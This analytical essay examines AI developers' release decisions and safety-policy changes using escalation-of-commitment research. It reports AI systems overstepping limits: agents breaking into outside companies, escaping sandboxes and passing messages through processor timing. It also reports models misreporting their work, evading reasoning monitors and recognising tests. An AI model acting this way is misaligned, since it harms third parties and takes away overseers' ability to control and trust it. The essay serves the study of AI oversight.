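The release of o1 was closer to a case of a leader overruling his staff's refusal. Kahn and colleagues' source said that many teams under Murati were convinced o1 was not ready, but that Altman pushed to release it almost as soon as OpenAI had trained it. The post-training team, which refines a model's answers to make them more helpful and safer, normally finishes before the launch, but it was still refining o1 more than two weeks afterwards.

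Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of the board committee that oversees safety, replied that OpenAI had evaluated o1 rigorously and released it safely.

Some staff reportedly thought o1 was too inconsistent and not safe enough. A company may reasonably risk the embarrassment of an inconsistent product, since most of the harm falls on the company, but an unsafe product can hurt other people. The published account does not separate the two objections. If the account is accurate, hierarchy explains the outcome better than groupthink does, because a more senior person overruled the people who objected, and they had not changed their minds.

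In April 2025, shortly before OpenAI released o3, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut the time for safety tests, giving some testers of its latest models only days. Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)* summarises the report. Testers had up to six months with GPT-4, and some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A person familiar with the o3 tests called the hurry reckless and blamed demand for the technology.

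OpenAI said it needed less time because it had automated some tests. A spokesperson told Obsolete, for its article *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, that the company's safety practices were still very rigorous, and suggested that descriptions of reduced testing were not very fair.

Both sides could be right. A set of test questions that once took people weeks can take a computer an afternoon, so fewer days need not mean fewer tests. But automated tests check for dangers people have already thought of, and people exploring a new model need time to find the others. To tell whether the shorter schedule mattered, researchers would need to know how many hours skilled people spent probing o3 and whether they had the final version. The public evidence supports a claim of time pressure, which the company disputes. It contains no sign of a reversal and too little about the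 discussions to test for groupthink or escalation.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT flatter its users and agree with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update three days later. In a post-mortem published in May, OpenAI said that some of its expert testers had felt before the release that the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard test results were good, and the small number of users who had tried the update seemed to like it. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases specifically measured this kind of flattery. OpenAI later said it had been wrong to go ahead with the release.

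The testers were in much the same position as Roger Boisjoly when NASA asked him to quantify his concern. They had relevant experience and a vague worry, while measurements supported going ahead. OpenAI in effect required the doubters to prove their case. That burden of proof explains the decision well, whether it had shifted to the doubters or had always been theirs.

The measurements also did not test whether the update was more helpful or merely more flattering. People tend to like flattery, so users would probably have preferred the update in either case. If 60% would prefer it either way, finding that 60% do prefer it is no evidence about which kind of update it is. The result therefore gave OpenAI little reason to set the testers' concern aside, just as the tests of cut O-rings gave Thiokol little reason to stop worrying about the cold.

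By this explanation, OpenAI could have made the same mistake without a deadline if it still trusted the same measurements. More time would have helped only if someone had used it to design a test for flattery.

### GPT-6 Astra: from "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model reaches it if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. It also counts as Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says that the company had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and OpenAI's *Safety overview*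 (2026) describe what followed:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Said it could not rule out Critical capability, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Said that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were good enough for release |
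| 3 September | Released Astra, with advanced cybersecurity work limited to a small group of testers |

OpenAI had already paused some of Astra's training for two weeks, after agents running on other models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July.

With the first announcement, OpenAI began to apply stricter controls to Astra because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. It did not wait for proof that the model was dangerous. Thiokol's engineers had wanted NASA to treat the cold the same way.

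Later tests gave more reason for concern. In one, OpenAI's experts had Astra attack a widely used browser in a laboratory, without giving it any ideas for the attack. It succeeded after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the browser's usual protections. Astra adapted its attack to the official version in another 12 hours.

Tests by Irregular, an outside company, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. OpenAI could have used that result as an excuse to avoid the Critical label, but it applied the label anyway.

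However, OpenAI could still release a model labeled Critical. The framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release, and OpenAI's leaders judge whether they are sufficient. The label was therefore easier to accept than one that would have kept Astra off the market.

### A reversal, or conditions met?

OpenAI called Astra an upcoming model on 7 August, paused only some of the internal work on it, and never announced that it would withhold it. What followed is therefore better described as a conditional approval, with OpenAI judging that it had met the conditions. Even if the pause counts as a refusal, OpenAI had changed the plan by September, so the question is whether the changes removed the danger.

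The first of two dangers OpenAI identified was that criminals or hostile governments would use Astra to attack computer systems. OpenAI trained the model to refuse more such requests, added systems that block dangerous answers, and reserved advanced security work for approved users. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that the ordinary version refuses to write even a demonstration of how to exploit a flaw. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests for such demonstrations under the ordinary safeguards and 92% under the settings for approved defenders. The public version was therefore much less dangerous in practice than the model that received the Critical label.

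These safeguards sometimes fail. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests designed to trick it into helping with an attack, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would have about a 59% chance of producing at least one answer (1 − 0.915¹⁰). For GPT-5.6 Sol the figure would be over 99%. Real attempts are not independent, and one answer is rarely enough for a serious attack, but the calculation shows why OpenAI also uses systems that block answers and suspends suspicious accounts. Four outside companies tested the combined safeguards and found no way round them that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

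The other danger was that Astra would attack something without being asked. OpenAI set up tests based on the Hugging Face incident. These gave a model very hard tasks and let it cheat by breaking into the systems around it. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. OpenAI also added monitors that read Astra's written reasoning and actions and can stop it.

This part of the case is weaker. OpenAI acknowledged on the day of release that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when testers told it to. The UK government's AI Security Institute studied the same problem before the release, but it had limited time and could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra while it carried out tasks.

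On 9 September, six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to explain how the tests of Astra's behaviour related to its training. The revised card also describes the limitations of the work in more detail and includes a warning that finding no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. The warning is correct, but it would have been more useful before the decision. The public record does not show how much weight the leaders gave this point on 1 September.

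Justified updating is the best-supported explanation for the change of position here. OpenAI raised its estimate of Astra's capabilities during August, and it approved the release because it had added protection, which is a relevant reason. The case would be stronger if OpenAI had said on 7 August what results would be good enough. It listed only the steps it would take, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra met a standard set in advance or OpenAI settled on the standard after seeing the results.

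Escalation of commitment is harder to rule out. OpenAI had put a lot of work into Astra, which might have made the company too easily satisfied with its own safeguards. But OpenAI also delayed parts of the development and restricted one of the model's most impressive abilities, and the theory would not lead us to expect either.

The evidence about time pressure is mixed. Two days before the release, OpenAI declined to give a specific date, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Unlike NASA, OpenAI had no publicly announced date to defend, though it may have had a private one. The British institute's shortage of time could mean that OpenAI was in a hurry, but the institute may also have had too few staff or received the model late for some other reason.

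Outsiders cannot properly test for groupthink because the final discussion and the Safety Advisory Group's advice are not public. OpenAI published only a summary of the report that informed the decision, partly because the details could help attackers. That is a good reason to withhold technical details, but OpenAI could still say when it chose the date and whether the group was unanimous.

### Learning by release

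OpenAI has long defended "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems, learning from how people use them, and improving the safeguards. *How we think about safety and alignment*, an OpenAI document, presents this as treating safety as a science. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, criticised the document in March 2025. He thought it biased the company towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025), which would permanently put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to wait.

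This criticism does not fit OpenAI's handling of Astra's cyber capability in August 2026 well, because OpenAI applied stricter controls when it could not rule out a danger. It fits the GPT-4o update much better, which OpenAI released in April 2025, seven weeks after Brundage's warning.

David Robinson, who had led work on transparency in OpenAI's safety team, made a broader criticism when he resigned in autumn 2026. In an essay in The Atlantic, he wrote that OpenAI was sprinting from one launch to the next without taking the care he thought necessary. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

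Robinson criticized the company's culture but called his colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026). People Matters quotes him as saying that AI companies should run like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with enough layers of protection that an ordinary human error cannot cause a disaster. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* adds that he thought he should have stayed and fought for change, but had found this nearly impossible at the speed the company was moving.

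An OpenAI spokesperson answered that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. The pauses over Astra support the claim about slowing down, but the claim about safe management is harder to accept because OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company that year.

Robinson's criticism resembles Diane Vaughan's account of NASA more than the popular story of managers who silenced their engineers. If a company expects to find and fix problems after each release, people have little reason to see those problems as warnings, because finding them confirms that the method works. Robinson, who oversaw 12 safety reports, was well placed to notice this. But a criticism of the general pace cannot show that any particular release was a mistake.

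Whether iterative deployment is sensible depends on how much harm the first failure would do. With the flattering version of GPT-4o, users noticed the fault quickly and OpenAI could restore the older version, so the company learned from the release with fairly little harm. If a model helped somebody damage a power grid, withdrawing it three days later would not repair the grid. Iterative deployment therefore becomes less suitable as models become more dangerous, which is close to what Robinson argued.

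### Comparing OpenAI with its rivals

These cases all concern OpenAI, but that does not show that OpenAI makes worse decisions than other developers. It may have had more launches that attracted attention, or more former employees willing to talk.

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026. He wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Tech Brew (2026) reports that he described constant pressure "to set aside what matters most". This sounds similar to what OpenAI's critics describe, but Sharma did not say exactly why he was leaving, and his remarks do not identify a release that went ahead against advice. They are much weaker evidence of how Anthropic decides on releases than of the pressure he felt there.

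The date of a conference held by Google, a rival, influenced when OpenAI launched GPT-4o, but this doesn't show how Google tests its own models. In 2023, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all made the same kind of voluntary promises to the White House, including independent safety testing. Andrew Strait, a former ethics and policy researcher at Google DeepMind, told the Washington Post that outsiders had no meaningful assurance that companies were following their internal policies. His point applies to companies that have drawn no public complaints as much as to OpenAI.

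The pressure from rivals, at least, affects other AI companies as well as OpenAI. The Hindustan Times reports that in September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) all agreed that they needed to slow AI development.

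## AI releases withdrawn and safety rules rewritten

Escalation theory predicts that a company will only rarely and slowly abandon a model it is about to launch. In September 2026, OpenAI abandoned a model a few weeks before its planned launch. Around the same time, it stopped and restarted its most advanced training, and seven weeks later it released a successor to the abandoned model.

### GPT-6.1 Astra withheld

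GPT-6.1 Astra was an update to the model OpenAI had released on 3 September. OpenAI planned to launch it in October, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report. On 28 September the company confirmed that it would not go ahead with the planned launch. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said in a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its scope and authorisation, or for how it described its work to users.

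Mint reports that in tests, the model sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or failed to report accurately what it had and had not done.

Jain described a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness". GPT-6.1 Astra did better than earlier models at avoiding laziness. If an AI agent is asked to update a database but lacks the password, a lazy agent gives up, while an overly persistent one may look for somebody else's. The persistence that made the model more useful may therefore also have made it more dangerous, and OpenAI turned down both together.

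OpenAI cancelled the release of its newest model one day before its annual developer conference, according to AFP's *OpenAI Cancels Release Of Newest Model Due To Safety Concerns* (2026). The company could have used the conference as an excuse to go ahead.

But it is not clear that anyone had to withdraw an approval. Planning a launch month is not the same as approving the model, and nothing public shows that OpenAI's leaders had already approved it. If they had not, the safety review worked as intended and nobody had to admit a mistake.

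OpenAI also lost fairly little by giving up the model. GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old, and OpenAI had added two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the week before. A spokesperson said on the same day that more models would come soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. GPT-6.1 Terra was one of those that followed, and its safety report is listed on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page. OpenAI lost an update but still had a flagship to sell, much as its fallback plan in 2024 would have let it keep GPT-4o's launch date.

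### What changed in GPT-6.2 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, days before its rival Anthropic went public. Bloomberg (2026) reports that OpenAI was then raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and had put off its own listing until the next year. OpenAI therefore had reasons to want a strong new product quickly, but this does not show that it chose the date because of them.

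SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives some idea of the pace of pre-release testing. SecureBio, an outside group that tests whether models could help someone misuse biology, got access on 26 October and sent preliminary findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release.

An early version of OpenAI's model rarely refused requests for help in evading screening when some of the surrounding protections were switched off. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every such request. Versions with the full protections had always refused them, so the public would probably never have seen the fault. Still, an outside objection changed the model within weeks of its launch, whereas the objections of Thiokol's engineers did not stop the Challenger launch.

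It is harder to establish whether OpenAI fixed the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra, because most of the published comparisons use GPT-6 Astra as the baseline. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports, for example, that the new model scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of multistep professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI published the safety results in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the launch. The main findings, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, use the same baseline.

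GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of alignment (whether a model does what people intend), particularly when working as an agent. Press accounts suggest that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at staying within its scope. If so, GPT-6.2 Astra was an improvement on GPT-6.1 Astra, but outsiders can't tell how large an improvement without GPT-6.1 Astra's scores.

The evidence on honest reporting is less reassuring, because GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, to leave out known obstacles when it described its work. Poor reporting was one of OpenAI's two stated reasons for withholding GPT-6.1 Astra, which GPT-6.2 Astra replaced. OpenAI could still have fixed the worst of the problem, since leaving out an obstacle may be less serious than claiming to have done something the model had not.

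Equal scores may also mean less than they appear to. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. thezvi concludes that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground.

Suppose, for example, that one model oversteps its authority in 10% of real tasks, but recognises half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. It will overstep in 5% of tests. If its successor recognises three-quarters of tests and also scores 5%, it oversteps in 20% of real tasks, twice as often as the first model. Nobody has shown that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves like this, but the scores alone cannot rule it out.

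GPT-6.2 Astra is also the first model OpenAI has released at the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research. The system card warns that such a model could weaken the safety measures for future models by misleading researchers about experiments. A model that leaves obstacles out of its reports is therefore more worrying when it does AI research than when it makes slides.

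OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), posted the day after the launch, says the company now requires stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use or from internal use to public release. It says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review these decisions, so it is unclear whether the group reviewed the decision to launch this model.

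The release is best described as a rejected plan that OpenAI revised and then approved. The argument that the release was justified is reasonable for the fault in scope but weak for the fault in reporting. That argument would be stronger if OpenAI published GPT-6.1 Astra's results alongside its successor's and said whether the people who objected to the first model accepted the second.

### Training stopped and restarted

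OpenAI also halted parts of its training twice in 2026. The first halt came after the Hugging Face break-in in July. It lasted two weeks, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*, though OpenAI did not restart its largest planned run until 28 August.

The second began on 20 September. An agent in training, which was meant to work offline, used a flaw to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes, and the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later, according to Mint. The agent was running on a research model, not GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most capable models, and all use of them with tools.

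OpenAI resumed advanced AI training on 1 October, 11 days after the halt began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. The main new condition was that the models would train without a connection to the live internet.

OpenAI had a good reason for this condition. After the Hugging Face break-in, it had cut most connections but kept some for purposes such as logging. During the September halt, teams of agents that OpenAI set to attack its own defences found flaws in almost all of these remaining connections, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*. Agents also escaped from the isolated virtual computers that held them. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that some found a way to pass messages by changing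 the contents of a processor's short-term memory and timing how long they took to load. OpenAI fixed the flaws and gave its models a stored collection of web pages to practise on.

OpenAI used its short pause to look for the danger that had prompted it and changed the plan in response, whereas Thiokol's managers did neither during their half-hour pause.

However, the terms have two weaknesses. OpenAI says it will keep models offline until better safeguards justify more access, but Engadget notes that it has not said which improvements would be enough. It also announced the restart only on 23 October, about three weeks after it happened, so outsiders could not question it beforehand. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, had found further weaknesses in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI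 said it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but neither group had checked the fixes.

Less is public about Anthropic, which disclosed in July that its model Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations during tests. At the end of August, Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had halted outside cybersecurity tests and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Exame (2026) reports that Anthropic later described tighter testing rules, including a temporary stop to some tests that gave models internet access. To improve security, Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the stage in which a model learns general patterns from huge amounts of data, for one recent model. A spokesperson mentioned this delay in November but did not say how long it was.

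### Doubts about the strongest unreleased models

On 24 November, a week after GPT-6.2 Astra came out, Mills (2026) reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely. The article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions.

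The sources gave two main technical reasons. First, companies train models partly by trial and error, rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models become better at getting the reward by cheating. Second, researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch this, but according to the sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a false account to satisfy whoever is monitoring them.

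Some sources thought the problems were solvable, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. A third option was for companies to keep their strongest models for internal use and sell only products built on them.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills that a dangerous model can do harm even if its developer never sells it, and that Anthropic might delay or withhold models even when this was expensive. Exame notes that neither company announced a general halt. Two days before the article appeared, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a limit on the most powerful systems until there were reliable ways to control them, but his proposal did not commit anyone to stopping. The next day, OpenAI began offering ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-6.2 Sol.

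The article is good evidence of serious disagreement, since two dozen people described it, but it does not show how common the doubts are. That is a small number compared with the staff of two large companies, and some of the sources work elsewhere. Worried people also have more reason to talk to a journalist. The article does not name the models, so readers cannot compare the claims with test results.

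A sceptic might add that calling a model too powerful to release is a way of advertising it. Even so, Anthropic's shares fell below their initial price for the first time that morning, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Other news may have caused the fall, and one morning's trading proves little.

Anthropic's reply points to the main problem with treating a decision not to release a model as a way out. The agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on models OpenAI was still testing. A company that keeps a dangerous model for itself still has to control it, and can use it to build a stronger one. The company has also paid for something it cannot sell, so the pressure to release it remains.

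### Evidence against escalation, or only delay?

These cases do count against a crude version of escalation theory, in which a company that has put enough work into a model will always launch it. GPT-6.1 Astra was nearly finished and was better than its predecessors in a way customers would have liked. OpenAI's wish to finish it should have been close to its strongest, yet the company gave the model up.

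The theory would predict little resistance, though, when a company loses little by giving something up, and OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell. A harder test would be deciding whether to withdraw a flagship model that had a public launch date and no replacement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has faced that choice in public.

It is also possible that the companies were only delaying. OpenAI's two training halts ended within weeks, and it released a more capable Astra 50 days after refusing to release GPT-6.1. OpenAI is most committed to building and selling ever more capable models, and none of these decisions stopped it from doing so.

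However, delay is often the right choice, because a short wait that removes a danger is better than launching at once or giving up. Giving up makes sense only if more time would not make the model safe enough. The employees who want to stop training believe it would not, while others at the same companies think the problem can be fixed. Calling the delays escalation assumes those who want to stop are right. Michael Bowen's objection about mistaking dilemmas for errors applies here too.

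A third possible explanation is that OpenAI wanted to avoid public embarrassment. Days before it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, it had disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of US government agencies. On the day it withheld the model, AFP reports, OpenAI apologised for its handling of a similar incident in Australia. The UK's AI Security Institute also published tests that day in which GPT-6 Astra carried out simulated attacks more often than earlier models. Launching another Astra model soon afterwards would have been awkward even if its test results had been better.

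The September training halt fits this explanation less well, because it had already lasted five days when OpenAI told the public about the incident on 25 September. OpenAI may have expected the news to come out eventually, but it was not responding to headlines about the incident.

Public incidents probably made it easier for OpenAI to be cautious but weren't the only reason it was. In Nickel and colleagues' experiments, managers were also more cautious after backing a failure than after missing an opportunity. If OpenAI reacted the same way, its caution may fade as the incidents of 2026 recede. The best evidence of lasting caution would be a refusal to launch during a quiet year, when launching would bring praise and few people would be watching for accidents.

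### Changing the rule instead of the decision

A company can also change a rule that requires it to stop. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that many safety frameworks include a commitment to halt development if a dangerous capability appears before the company has suitable safeguards. Many also include a procedure for updating the policy, which a company can use to remove that commitment.

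The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up. Version 3.0, from February 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a similar exception. The framework requires safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model with High capability, and also during development for a model with Critical capability. But the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to lower these requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must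 also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

Both changes rest on the argument that one company's restraint achieves little if others go ahead. If a careful developer stops alone, a less careful one takes the lead, and protecting one model does little good if criminals can use another that is just as capable.

The second point is partly right. Suppose weaker safeguards on OpenAI's model would allow 20 more attacks if no other model could help the attackers. If the attackers behind 18 of these would otherwise have used the rival's model, the weaker safeguards cause only two extra attacks. That is much less harm, but still some. Nobody can know in advance how many attackers would have used the rival's model, and a company that wants to release its own will be tempted to assume that nearly all of them would have.

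OpenAI's condition that it must stay safer than its rival limits the damage but does not prevent a gradual decline in safety standards. If the rival weakens its protections again, OpenAI may weaken its own while staying slightly safer. The rival can then cite OpenAI's lower standard to defend its own.

Anthropic's condition has a different weakness. Suppose two companies are level, and each would pause only if it had a clear lead. Neither would pause, even if both thought it wise, although firm pledges from both would have stopped them. The condition therefore rules out a pause in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

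The defence is that Anthropic could only pledge for itself. If its rivals would never have stopped, keeping the pledge might have lost it the lead without making anyone safer. This was easier to argue in February than in September, when the heads of several rival companies agreed they needed to slow down. Some of them might join a pause if they trusted the others to do the same.

Anthropic paused some of its training that summer and later delayed the pretraining of another model, even without the old pledge, so the title of Transformer's article, *The end of voluntary pauses*, was an overstatement. But saying that a company "may" hold back is a much weaker promise than saying that it will. Employees who want to stop a launch can no longer cite a written commitment that settles the matter, and have to persuade the leaders each time.

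### Learning or waiver

Each of NASA's six waivers of the launch constraint on the shuttle's boosters left a signed record, and the constraint still applied to the next flight. A company that rewrites a rule needs no waiver, because the new text covers every later model. Someone who reads only the new text would not know that anything had once been forbidden.

Companies still need to be able to change their rules, because early rules for a new technology will often be wrong. OpenAI clearly learned from experience when it banned internet access during training. It had believed it could safely keep a few connections, but its agents broke through almost all of them.

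Anthropic's revision is harder to classify. The strength of the competition is relevant to what a pause would achieve, but it isn't evidence of how dangerous the models are. Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the original pledge, so the basic problem was not new. It had a reason to change the policy if it had learned since then that the others would not follow, but the change was closer to a waiver if the promise had merely become harder to keep.

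Legal duties may limit how companies rewrite their safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company's practices match requirements in California and the European Union. It keeps the Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks, and that framework includes practices that go beyond legal requirements. OpenAI can change those practices on its own, so they are the most exposed to pressure from a launch date or a competitor.

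One way to judge a revised safety rule is to check what the old rule would have required. If Anthropic's 2023 pledge would have allowed everything the company has trained since February 2026, dropping it has not yet made a difference. But if the company would have had to pause under the pledge and did not, the revision had the same effect as a waiver, whatever the reason for it.

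## Measures against mistaken reversals

Anthropic's 2023 pledge to pause training was a kind of stopping rule, a limit set in advance at which a project has to stop. Researchers have tested stopping rules and several other remedies for escalation of commitment, mostly on people who keep funding a bad project. Remedies for mistaken reversals are slightly different because they have to make a sound refusal harder to withdraw without making a mistaken one permanent.

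### Stopping rules

A stopping rule lets people set a limit before they have spent much or grown attached to the plan. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) asked senior executives whether to drop a failing new product, and tested five ways of making them more willing to do so. Bringing in a new decision-maker worked best, followed closely by committing executives in advance to a ready-made rule. Having executives write their own rules at launch did not help much, nor did giving them better information. No method completely removed the bias toward continuing.

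This matters for AI developers because they write their own safety frameworks, and someone enthusiastic about a product can easily set a limit they never expect to reach. A framework has a little more protection than the executives' own rules, since whoever wrote it may not be running a launch two years later, but the company can also rewrite it.

Setting a minimum can backfire when results fall just short of it. In *The goal is attainable* (Liang, 2021), 128 business students considered a car valve that had won 23.75% of its market, less than its maker had planned. Among students who had read that the valve needed at least 25%, 72.6% wanted to continue, compared with 50.8% of those given no minimum. Students given the minimum thought the result less bad and the goal easier to reach, apparently because they compared the valve's share with the minimum and paid less attention to the original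 plan. The gap in willingness to continue was largest among students who had taken over the valve from somebody else (68.8% with the minimum, 35.5% without).

In a second experiment, some students had a rule to end the project if its share was below 10%. The share was 9.5%, and 60% of the students with the rule continued, compared with 42.9% of those without it. This difference could be due to chance. In both experiments, the result narrowly missed the limit, so they do not show what students would have done with a result far below it.

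People can make the same mistake with safety tests. Suppose a framework requires a model to refuse 95% of dangerous requests and the model refuses 94%. People may start looking for one more percentage point and stop asking whether the model is safe. It should help to have someone outside the project apply the rule, and to decide beforehand what happens if a model narrowly fails.

A stopping rule sometimes ends a project that should have continued. For example, a valve with 23.75% of its market might still have made money.

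### A new decision-maker

In 1987 Barry Staw and Jerry Ross advised companies to replace managers midway through a project, or to have different people make the first and later decisions, since a newcomer has no earlier choice to defend. They also suggested rewarding honest reports as much as good results, and telling capable managers that a failed decision had been reasonable at the time, so that the managers would feel less need to rescue it.

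Barton, Duchon and Dunegan (1989), in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions for the Management*, tested the first two suggestions on 123 employees of an international engineering firm. The firm's managers helped make the scenario realistic, but the decision was hypothetical. In the scenario, the firm had set aside $100,000 to win a $1 million sale. It had spent $60,000 when the customer seemed about to choose a competitor. Spending the remaining $40,000 gave a 20% chance of getting everything back, so continuing would lose $80,000 on average, while stopping would lose $60,000.

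Half the employees imagined that they had authorised the spending, and half that a predecessor had. They also read either that this person had shown good judgement, or that the judgement had been poor and the result could be seen as a disaster. These are the shares who chose to continue:

| Who authorised the spending | After praise | After criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | 68% of 31 | 31% of 29 |
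| A predecessor | 39% of 28 | 50% of 30 |

Handing the decision to a newcomer helped only when the original manager had been praised. After criticism, newcomers were if anything more willing to continue than the original managers, though that difference could easily be due to chance. Overall, 50% of the people who had authorised the spending continued it, compared with 45% of the newcomers. Telling managers that they had chosen well made them persist more, the opposite of what Staw and Ross intended.

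Barton and colleagues conclude that a firm may do better to keep the original manager and present disappointing results harshly. This advice is risky. The managers who received criticism also rated further spending as riskier, so they may have read the criticism as information about the sale. If a firm blames people for bad results, they will probably report fewer of them, which would defeat Staw and Ross's third suggestion.

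Evidence from real decisions is somewhat more favourable. *Banking on Commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation. But when the organisation was likely to intervene, some lenders resisted giving a borrower a worse risk rating and then committed more to that borrower.

Capability thresholds could have the same side effect. If a High or Critical rating brings in outside reviewers and delays a launch, the people who assign the rating have a reason to keep it low.

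The case for handing a decision to someone else has also weakened, because responsibility may matter less than Staw thought. In the replication by Dhanda and colleagues, handing a failing division to a newcomer would have moved only about 7% of the budget. Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009), in *Preference-based escalation*, found that people responsible for a project persisted because they liked it more, and that responsibility had no further effect. Newcomers who liked the project reinvested about as much as those who had started it, so replacing a manager with an equally keen deputy should change very little.

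Any benefit of handing the decision to a newcomer may not last. Schultze and Schulz-Hardt (2022) ran two experiments in *Does change of responsibility reduce escalating commitment?* and found no evidence in the first that the benefit lasted over time. FORRT classes the replication as mixed. A newcomer's advantage could plausibly fade, because after approving one payment the newcomer also has a decision to defend.

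A company may be able to keep the original manager and avoid the bias. Boulding, Guha and Staelin (2017), in *Do We Really Need to Change the Decision Maker?*, presented some first investments as real options, which are payments that buy the right to continue or stop later, once more is known. People who first assessed a project this way took later bad news about the key event more seriously and escalated less. In such cases, keeping the same decision-maker was better than bringing in a new one. When a company first funds a model, it could apply this by naming the test results that would make it stop.

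A newcomer also knows less than the person they replace. Anyone who had taken over Thiokol's decision at 10:30 p.m. would have had half an hour to learn how the joint worked. Handing over a launch decision makes sense only if the new person has followed the project for some time without running it.

### Accountability for the process

Managers judged by their results may gamble on rescuing a failing project, because only a recovery will restore their reputation. If the company instead judges them by how they reached their decisions, those who weighed the evidence properly are safe after a bad outcome. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, reported that accountability for the decision process reduced commitment to a losing course.

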